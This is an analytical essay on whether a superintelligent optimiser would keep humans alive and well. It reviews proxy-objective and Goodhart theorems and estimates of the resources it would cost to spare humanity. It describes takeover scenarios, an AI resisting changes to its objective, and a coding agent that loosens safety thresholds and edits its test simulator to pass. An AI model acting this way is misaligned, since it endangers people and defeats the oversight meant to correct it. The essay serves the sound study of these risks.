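# Whether a superintelligent optimiser would preserve human welfare, and whether humans should adapt to it

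## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligent optimiser is a hypothetical AI system that is far better than any human at almost every kind of thinking and uses this ability to pursue some objective as effectively as it can. AI researchers and philosophers disagree about what would happen to people if one existed, and about whether people should adapt to it, serve it, give way to it, or refuse to build it.

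Suppose a government hands its economy to an AI system and tells it to run the economy as efficiently as possible. The country's thirty million people eat, occupy land that could hold solar panels, and use electricity at inconvenient hours. Most of them do work that the system could do better and more cheaply. Nobody thought to mention them in the instruction. The same problem arises if the system runs a laboratory, whose technicians need sleep and safety rules, or a whole planet. Would the system keep the people well, keep them alive but otherwise ignore them, or get rid of them?

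Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, starts from the same property on a smaller scale. Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that organisations adopt AI systems because they are cheap and tireless and do not object. A police state used to need many human watchers, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to the press, and he expects a language model to do neither. His most extreme examples are systems that need so much computing power that they draw energy away from growing food, and systems that eliminate humanity before it can interfere because that is the best way to meet their objective. Carlini treats all of this as one spectrum, but the cases differ in whether somebody still owns the objective. In the milder cases somebody does, perhaps an employer or a criminal, and other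 people can fight that person by ordinary means, whereas there may be no such person in the most extreme cases.

### Terms

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive task, such as economics, chip design and military strategy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also allows for a higher bar, a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that progress has no natural ceiling at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human in three days. The Go example is good evidence of how fast a machine can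 surpass people once it has a clear signal to learn from, but weaker evidence about running a country, because economies lack Go's fixed rules and clear winner.

An *optimiser* is a system that chooses the actions it predicts will score highest on its objective. A route planner that compares roads and returns the quickest is a simple example. Ability and optimisation are separate properties in principle, since a brilliant system could answer questions without having plans of its own. MIRI nevertheless thinks superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented, and companies already train their systems to complete long tasks because customers pay for that.

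A system's *objective* is the measure by which it ranks outcomes. Programmers can write one by hand, for example by programming a factory controller to maximise tonnes of steel per day. A system can also acquire an objective in training, in which case nobody can find it by reading the code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

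A *proxy objective* stands in for what people want but captures only part of it. If hospital managers want healthy patients and reward short waiting lists, staff may shorten the lists by striking names off them. Efficiency is a proxy in the government example above. Human approval is also a proxy. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in lectures in November 2026 that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

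A *terminal goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues only as a means. If a student puts up with chemistry because she wants to be a doctor, being a doctor is her terminal goal and learning chemistry is an instrumental one. A machine that runs a steel industry might give its engineers excellent medical care and short hours because healthy engineers make more steel. Their welfare is then an instrumental goal, which the machine stops pursuing once robots can make the steel.

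The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two further claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. For example, a machine could be better at moral philosophy than any professor and use that ability only to predict professors' objections. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of counting grains of sand would both do better with more electricity and with nobody switching them off.

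Together, these claims raise the worry that a superintelligent machine might not care about people but would still have a use for the land and power they live on. Neither claim settles what will happen. Orthogonality is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so we cannot infer from it which goals training will produce. Convergence is about the reasons a machine would have to acquire resources, and other reasons could outweigh them.

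### Four outcomes

Discussions of AI risk tend to run several futures together. The "extinction doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe covers both the end of the species and its permanent disempowerment, that is, people's loss of the ability to influence what happens to them. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes Christiano as putting at "maybe 20 percent" the chance that within a year AI stops a person from living normally, because the person is dead, enslaved or caught in collateral damage. For someone deciding whether to slow AI down, the lumping may do little harm, since every item is bad. It does more harm to anyone asking how people would live alongside a superintelligence, because an argument that they would survive is often no argument that they would live well. It helps to keep four outcomes apart:

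- Extinction: no humans remain.
- Survival without power: people stay alive on terms that they do not set, and the terms may be miserable.
- Welfare without a say: people live good lives and decide nothing of importance. Children in a good home live roughly like this, except that children grow up.
- Inclusion: people have a secure share of resources and a say in decisions, beyond being kept alive.

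The boundaries between these outcomes are less clear than the list suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, counts humanity as extinct if an AI takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He also counts a person as dead if an AI system has turned them into an extremely different person without their informed consent. If machines rewired everyone to approve of the machines, he would therefore count the whole population as dead, even though everyone would still be biologically alive. Those people might be faring very well if welfare consists of pleasant experience or satisfied preferences, but they would be faring badly if it consists of objective goods such as knowledge and freedom. Greenblatt also allows for outcomes worse than death, so extinction is not necessarily the worst outcome.

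A *takeover* means AI systems gaining effectively all power against the intentions of the people who built them. Christiano offers a test: after a takeover, anyone who wanted to stop the systems, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In the case of the government and its economy, there is no takeover at first, because the government gives the power away. Greenblatt's definition also excludes power that AI systems acquire by trading with humans, provided the systems largely keep their side of the deals. So people could lose their say through a long series of sensible bargains, and his estimates of deaths from takeover would not apply to that case.

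### Four reasons to keep people well

Greenblatt thinks that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, all humans would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Human survival therefore depends largely on whether an optimiser would have such a motive, which could come from four sources.

The optimiser's objective may cover human welfare. The government could have added a clause about health and freedom, or trained the system on examples of people living well. Of the four reasons, this one concerns welfare most directly, and an objective with the right content could also lead to inclusion. The weakness is that the clause or the examples are only a proxy for welfare, and there are formal results on what strong optimisation does to whatever a proxy leaves out.

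The system may need people as workers, as customers, or as a source of something it cannot make for itself. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubts that this need would last. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points to the horse population, which fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile even though horses had not become any worse at pulling.

A superintelligent optimiser may care about humans a little. Soares grants that plenty of horses are still around because some people enjoy having them. *Slight kindness* is a system's willingness to spend a tiny share of its resources on what existing weaker beings want. Christiano replied to Soares that sparing humanity would take so few resources that even a faint preference could be enough. Soares thinks instilling the right kind of faint preference is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

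Others may also give the system an incentive to preserve human welfare. Courts and armies could do this while they can still penalise it, and so could a rival AI. Greenblatt adds more speculative parties, such as aliens the system might meet later, who would reward it for having kept humans alive.

The sections on mechanisms test these reasons in turn, and one could hold even if the others fail. Need and outside pressure depend on circumstances that a growing system can change, while a goal that includes people might last as long as the system does, if someone manages to build it in. The reasons also differ in what they could secure for people. Workers whom nobody can replace have the leverage to demand a share and a vote, but a faint preference for human survival might, as Greenblatt notes, leave people in a shelter while the oceans boil. Each reason also has to outweigh any reasons the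 system has to do harm. Soares observes, for example, that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, and the existing one may prefer to act before they do.

### Who holds what

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Soares expect extinction by default. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) gives the core claim of their 2025 book, which is that the builders of superhuman AI lose control of it by default. MIRI states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, because the system will very probably have the wrong goals. Soares has been less categorical than the book's title. In a reply to Christiano, he wrote that he was not arguing with high confidence against some small human future, on a converted asteroid or in a zoo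 kept by aliens, and that such a future matters little compared with the loss of everything else.

Christiano and Greenblatt think an AI takeover is a grave danger but that humans could plausibly survive it. Christiano puts the chance of takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, though he acknowledges that no quantitative model supports any such number. He told Soares that a takeover would have more like a 50% than a 99% chance of killing billions of people. Greenblatt guesses that it would kill about half of all living people in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Neither considers survival a good outcome, because Greenblatt expects the survivors to be disempowered and Christiano says a takeover would end human sovereignty even if nobody died.

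Others expect intelligence to bring benevolence. Some moral realists, who think there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, expect a good enough reasoner to find those truths and act on them. According to a related argument, a system that rewrites itself to improve must be able to tell better from worse, and the same judgment would let it see that a goal such as making endless steel is arbitrary. One reply is that telling better from worse requires only a standard, which could be the amount of steel produced. Even if the optimists are right, a benevolent system could look after people's welfare without giving them a say in how they are governed.

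Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity, and they do not judge an outcome mainly by whether humans survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it.

Many experts doubt that an uncontrollable superintelligence is coming. Amadori and colleagues sort them into two camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence soon but think its operators will keep control of it, in which case everyone else's welfare would depend on what those operators want. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor overwhelming power or ending civilisation.

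*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence about what divides these people. The researchers used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, and traced the contradictions mainly to forecasts and to beliefs about what causes what. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, and its guests may reason differently in private. Still, the finding is a reason to examine mechanisms before values. Successionism is the likely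 exception, because a successionist could accept all of Yudkowsky's forecasts and welcome the result.

These disputes have become urgent in late 2026 because people close to the leading laboratories now say superintelligence could be months away. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and a risk of takeover over that year closer to 10% than to 1%. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote the same month that "Superintelligence is arriving". In the same post, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he rejected any "handover"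 of society to AI and called for a technology that leaves all humans with more agency.

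## What optimisation does to welfare that the objective omits or misstates

The government told an AI system to run its economy as efficiently as possible, but efficiency is a ratio of output to input, so the instruction has no content until somebody specifies both. A farm's efficiency can be measured in kilograms of wheat per hour of labour, per litre of water or per hectare of land, and a farmer who switches from maximising one ratio to maximising another may end up with a very different farm.

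What people consume can count as an input or an output in the ratio, depending on how output is defined. If the output is steel, the bread that thirty million people eat and the electricity that heats their homes are inputs, and the system can raise the ratio by cutting them. If the output is years of healthy life, heating homes is part of what the economy is meant to produce.

Making welfare the output helps, but maximising a ratio is still risky. A hospital that maximised cures per pound could score well by treating only ear infections. A system that maximised welfare per kilowatt-hour could likewise look after a few people whose tastes require little energy, and it would have no reason to keep anyone else alive. Somebody would also have to choose a measure of welfare, which would leave things out. How much harm an optimiser does through such gaps is partly a mathematical question.

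### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple model in which a person values L attributes of the world, such as health, leisure and clean air, and is better off whenever any of them increases. The person can change the world only through a robot, and can tell it about only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot therefore maximises a proxy that depends only on those J attributes.

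The attributes draw on the same limited resources. The model represents this with a cost function that rises whenever any attribute rises and has to stay within a limit. Once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as possible.

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state under this process, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose the proxy omits leisure and leisure is still above its minimum. The robot could raise the proxy by lowering leisure slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the world has not reached its final state. The robot would lower leisure even if it didn't dislike it, because leisure uses resources and adds nothing to the score.

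Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because those are easier to measure. Suppose the feed starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), which gives the highest possible utility, 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising the proxy moves the feed to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

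A different starting point shows why people might fail to notice the danger. Suppose the feed begins with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement, at (1, 1, 7, 7), and the robot draws on the two omitted attributes equally:

| Each attribute in the proxy | Each omitted attribute | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
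| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot makes the person better off for a long time, then worse off, even though its behaviour and objective stay the same. In the last and most wasteful step, it gives up two units of diversity and well-being to gain about 0.14 units of what it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

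### How bad it can get

Theorem 1 leaves open whether the final state is bad, because the floors might be comfortable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the result can be arbitrarily bad. For any level of utility, however low, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be *compact*, which means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.

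The condition holds, roughly, when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that the utility from spending another unit of resource on it shrinks towards zero. If it holds, then for any level of utility there is a floor low enough that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person at or below that level. If it fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised in a way that keeps returning the person to a tolerable level. It would fail, for example, if a person were always willing to trade leisure for income at the same rate and the economy allowed the trade at that rate.

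Whether utility can become "arbitrarily low" therefore depends on how low the floors are. With floors at zero, utility in the four-attribute example never falls below 14.1. Lower floors require a slight change to the example, because squares grow again below zero. Suppose instead that each unit of an omitted attribute below zero frees one unit of resource. Utility then ends at about −4.5 with floors at −10, and at about −175 with floors at −100.

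For human beings, many of the floors are at death. Food consumption, for example, cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero when a person dies. Theorem 1 would still mean extinction if nothing in the objective required living people. An outcome much worse than extinction is possible, but it would require the further assumption that people's suffering could somehow keep freeing resources.

The model also assumes that every attribute uses resources and never helps the proxy, so the proof of Theorem 1 does not cover the steel industry's engineers, whose health raises output. If keeping one valley's air clean uses no resources that the system could put towards its proxy, the system gains nothing by polluting the air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems therefore do not establish how much of a superintelligence's resources people would use or whether it would need them.

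Misstating welfare can be much less harmful than omitting it. In the earlier example with floors at zero, suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives the last two only half the weight they deserve. The optimum is then about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), and utility is 19.0 out of a possible 20. Even a tenth of the proper weight gives 15.5, compared with 14.1 for no weight. The losses are smaller because, with squares, the first units of any attribute take few resources and later units take more. If every unit took the same amount, a robot maximising a weighted sum of attributes would put everything into those with the highest weight and nothing into one with 99% of that weight. An objective that undervalues people is therefore safest for them when their basic needs take few resources to meet.

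### Changing the objective along the way

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any rise in the proxy is a real improvement. But the designers would then have to protect many things that they have not listed and may not know about.

The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of some omitted attribute to gain almost nothing on the proxy. The only sure protection against that is to switch the robot off before it starts.

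Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that no other feasible state would give at least the same proxy score with smaller changes to the world. An efficient robot will still reduce any attribute that the proxy omits whenever doing so raises the proxy score.

It does make updating work, at least for a while. The person should build the proxy from the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource. At (1, 1, 7, 7), a unit of resource spent on either of the first two attributes does seven times as much good as one spent on either of the last two, so a proxy made of the first two is a good one. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four are equally worthwhile, and the person should stop the robot. If the robot also keeps the omitted attributes fixed between updates, and the person keeps choosing the right pair to trade against each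 other, the process converges on the best feasible state.

These results hold only if a person can observe every attribute that matters, including the ones missing from the proxy. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and it must not interfere with the updates. A superintelligence could violate the last two conditions, because it might act much faster than any government and would have an instrumental reason to stop people from changing its goal.

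### How much an objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask more generally how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe. Their result applies however designers produce the objective, including by training on human judgments, so it does not depend on anyone giving a superintelligence a short list of attributes.

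Marklund and colleagues study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about. An example is an objective that rewards curing cancer rather than copying what good doctors do. They think the promise of superintelligence depends on such objectives, because designers can use them to ask for things nobody knows how to do. But these objectives also let a capable system choose methods nobody would have approved.

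Marklund and colleagues model a designer with true preferences over outcomes and an agent with a proxy for those preferences. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy score. *Mutual information*, measured in bits, is how much the proxy reveals about the true preferences. If the designer conveys the preferences in a message, such as a set of rated examples or a written constitution, the message must be at least that many bits long.

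Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best the designer can expect from a plan chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, and the world will carry on as before. The *primordial value* is the best the designer can expect when a fully capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such an agent would make large and essentially arbitrary changes to the world. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between the two baselines. Catastrophe in this sense is worse than having no AI, but it need not involve extinction.

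The main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

bits required ≥ D / p

Here p is the *attainability* of outcomes. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent aiming at it could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the value for the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold is from the primordial value. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins, one with a probability of heads equal to the threshold and the other with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. In typical cases, D grows with the number of bits the designer would need to pick out a single safe outcome.

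Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be possible. Describing one good future is no use if the agent cannot reach it. If each good future has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the designer needs a list of about a million. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the whole record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

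The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must maximise the proxy exactly, and the designer must fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Whether an outcome is attainable must be unrelated to whether it is good. Most importantly, the values of different outcomes must be independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives the agent no information about any other. Human preferences don't meet this last condition, since someone who knows that people in Lagos want clean water can reasonably guess that people in Lima want it too.

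Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which the agent can generalise perfectly within a group of outcomes but not between groups. The formula is the same, except that p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this may change little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems right for narrow groups. But if one group were as broad as "everyone is fed, healthy and free", a superintelligence could nearly always reach some outcome in it. Then p would be close to 1, and the designer might need only one entry on the list. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

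The bound also depends heavily on its inputs. In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, the formula gives about 8.5 billion bits, or roughly one gigabyte. If only one outcome in a trillion is safe, the figure is still under five gigabytes. For the requirement to be out of reach, safe outcomes have to be far rarer than that, or far less attainable. Marklund and colleagues think they are, but this is an estimate that the theorem does not establish. The formula also gives only a minimum, so an objective with enough bits could still be unsafe.

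Marklund and colleagues give a more concrete example of how things could go wrong. An electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The company could forbid this trick once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

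The paper also proves a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law", about an agent that is penalised for straying from the ignorant but harmless plans behind the contemporary value. However few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than the contemporary value, provided only that some of the harmless plans might turn out better than others. The theorem does not show how to find that combination or how large the benefit would be, and it could be tiny. A company that limited a superintelligence's optimisation in this way would also lose much of the capability it built the system to provide.

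### When a measure stops working

All of this reflects *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is a rule of thumb, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse.

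El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when optimising a measure fails to serve the true goal. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an error, and optimisation as picking the options that score highest. The result depends on the *tail* of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average, while adult height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

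Suppose an AI system scores a million plans for the country and adopts the one with the highest score. If the errors in the scores are distributed like heights, with no extreme outliers, the winner is probably a good plan whose score is somewhat too high. If they are distributed like wealth, with a few enormous values, the winner probably has an enormous error in its favour. For example, it may score well because hospitals stop recording deaths.

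When the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution, choosing options with higher scores keeps improving the result on average, even though the measure becomes worse at ranking the very best options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign and shows that it still holds when the error is correlated with the goal, provided that both are normal and the goal varies more than the error.

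When the true goal has a maximum and the error in the score follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat thicker than a bell curve's, optimisation improves results on the true goal for a while. Those results then level off, however much further the score rises.

Optimisation does harm when the tail is heavier still. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a goal with a maximum and an error that follows a power law, as large fortunes roughly do. As optimisation increases, the goal first improves, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its level without optimisation. As a rough guide for such cases, they calculate that a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal is only good enough to pick out the better half of the options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

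*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found a similar pattern for language models. Companies usually penalise a model during training for drifting far from its original behaviour. If the errors in its score have a heavy tail, the model can still earn an extremely high score while drifting very little and becoming no more useful than before. The word "catastrophic" is misleading here, since it means only that training failed to make the model more useful.

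Whether falling back to the unoptimised level is harmless depends on which options the system is choosing among. The average thing an untrained robot might do is fall over, but the average world a superintelligence could build may be uninhabitable. These correspond to Marklund and colleagues' contemporary and primordial baselines, and the gap between them largely explains why greater capability makes a bad measure more dangerous.

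The results get worse when the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most common where the goal is lowest. Choosing by the measure then drives the goal down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal cannot fall below zero and optimisation pushes it towards zero. Such dependence could arise when officials hide a famine, since they might report their best harvest in the year when the most people starve.

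Omission creates the same kind of dependence. In the four-attribute example, the proxy's error equals the contribution of the omitted attributes, so the proxy overrates a state most when those attributes are lowest. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue without proving it that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They also point out that nobody can measure the tail of the error without knowing the true goal, which should make both optimists and pessimists less confident.

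### Do the results apply to real systems?

One reply is that AI systems now learn rich human concepts from data. A model trained on millions of biographies, medical records and tenants' complaints contains a lot of information about what makes a life go well. If its objective used all of that information, it might omit no important attribute, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems would not apply. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem would not apply either, because a learned concept of welfare lets a system evaluate new outcomes by their resemblance to familiar ones.

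Some evidence supports this reply. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score text as a stand-in for human approval. They used the models to score tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot answers, and searched for odd strings that would earn unusually high scores. Most of the results suggested light tails, though one was ambiguous. But these were small models scoring short texts, and a plan for a country has many more places where a large error could go unnoticed.

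Light-tailed errors are also not enough if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a measure is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad options but makes errors about mediocre ones. Strong optimisation then selects mediocre options, because only they can be overrated. They suspect that some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why, in earlier experiments, training a language model hard on a reward model made its true performance worse.

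A learned concept may also fail in cases unlike its training data. Maier and colleagues mention image models that learn to recognise insects in natural photographs but fail when the background is unusual, because they have come to associate insects with leaves. A system that searches for the highest-scoring version of "a good life" will often consider lives very different from any in its training data. A system can also have an accurate concept of welfare without having welfare as a goal, as the orthogonality thesis implies. Learning from data therefore gives good reason to doubt that collapse is guaranteed, but weaker reason to think that a learned objective is safe under extreme optimisation.

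Another reply is that real objectives change. Companies retrain their models constantly, and a government could amend its instruction after the first bad winter. Marklund and colleagues accept that this matters, and their theorem covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. They suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want by watching them and asking about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open whether this would avert catastrophe.

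Revision also depends on someone noticing the problem. In the table above, the time to revise the objective is when true utility reaches 20, but anyone who watches only the proxy sees steady progress before and after that point. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), current models that exploit a flawed reward rarely fail completely and instead learn to look good under evaluation. People can still investigate and retrain such models. They would have to revise a superintelligence's objective before it could resist, unless it accepted correction.

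A more basic objection is that trained systems may not maximise any fixed measure of outcomes. Maier and colleagues agree that a trained model almost certainly does not maximise its training objective exactly, because it can represent only some behaviours, it learns from limited data, and its developers stop training before it reaches the optimum. Marklund and colleagues add that companies often train a system and then freeze it, after which it no longer explicitly optimises anything. They do not settle whether it might still act as if it were optimising.

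This objection could be grounds for more concern about welfare or for less. Maier and colleagues stress that the same imperfections separate a system's behaviour from what its designers wrote down, so training might fail to instil even a well-written clause about human welfare. On the other hand, a system that stops a little short of the maximum could do much less damage, because the last gains in the proxy do the most harm. In the four-attribute example, a robot that settled for 99% of the highest possible proxy score could leave each omitted attribute at 1 instead of 0. At 85%, it could leave each at about 3.7, with a true utility of 19.5 out of 20.

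## What it would cost a superintelligence to leave humans alive

An objective that omits people is dangerous to them mainly if keeping them alive takes resources the system could use elsewhere. Suppose the system that runs the government's economy has become superintelligent, holds effectively all power, and gives people's lives no weight, positive or negative. It gains nothing from hurting them as an end in itself, so their survival depends on what they use up and whether they get in its way.

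### How people could die of indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence could gain energy by burning Earth's forests as well as collecting sunlight, as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. The gain would be small compared with the billions of years of sunlight still to come. He estimates, from an old calculation he has not rechecked, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same patch. The system might also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze Earth even if no machine ever touched a person.

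Christiano, in a comment on Soares's essay, thinks that damage from rapid industrial growth is a more important and more plausible threat. Nearly all the energy that machines use becomes heat, and Earth has to get warmer to radiate more heat into space. If machines powered by nuclear fusion used a hundred times as much energy as humanity does now, they would add between 1% and 2% to the heat that Earth absorbs from the Sun and warm the planet by about 1°C. At a thousand times present use, the warming would be roughly 10°C. Doubling today's energy use every year would reach that level in ten years, and about four more doublings would bring the oceans close to boiling. A system that needs neither crops nor breathable air would have little reason to stop this growth.

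People might also be a threat, because they could build a rival system. Soares thinks killing everyone sounds easier than detecting and stopping every attempt by clever people to do so while evading monitoring. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what the humans need to stay alive. Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

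That seems right for a system that has already won, but not for one that is still fighting. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI systems that attempt a takeover are relatively weak, because they would have more trouble ensuring success without killing people. Failed attempts could also kill many people. But a system that still needs human allies may have a temporary reason to kill fewer.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

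Some people who want faster AI development argue that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies to them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines a system that is building a Dyson sphere and could leave a hole in it so that sunlight still reaches Earth. Earth has a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres and lies at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that strikes it is

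πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who owns a luxury-goods empire and whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to send $77 to any particular stranger.

The analogy supports the narrow point that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to give it up. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, and that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. He also calculates that powering every human body, at 100 watts each, would take 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A system that cared about people could therefore keep them alive even in a small solar system, but without caring it would have no reason to, however much energy it had.

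The Arnault analogy does not show that a superintelligence would be indifferent to humans, which is a claim Yudkowsky argues for elsewhere. It may also make refusal look more natural than it is. Arnault could not afford to give $77 to everyone alive, whereas there is only one Earth, and its inhabitants would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. Yudkowsky partly answers this by pointing out that if Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. But humans may not be a random choice for a superintelligence, since they built it.

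### Copies, people and the planet

Greenblatt estimates the resources needed to preserve humans as a share of all the resources that AI systems could eventually reach, including those of other galaxies. Keeping people as digital copies of their brains would take the smallest share. Keeping them physically alive would take more, and preserving Earth from catastrophic environmental damage would take more still. The last column converts his estimates into shares of Arnault's fortune.

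| What the system preserves | Share of its eventual resources | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| People as digital copies | About one trillionth, perhaps less | About 17 cents |
| People in their bodies | More than digital copies but less than preserving Earth | Somewhere in between |
| Earth | Probably less than one billionth | Less than $170 |

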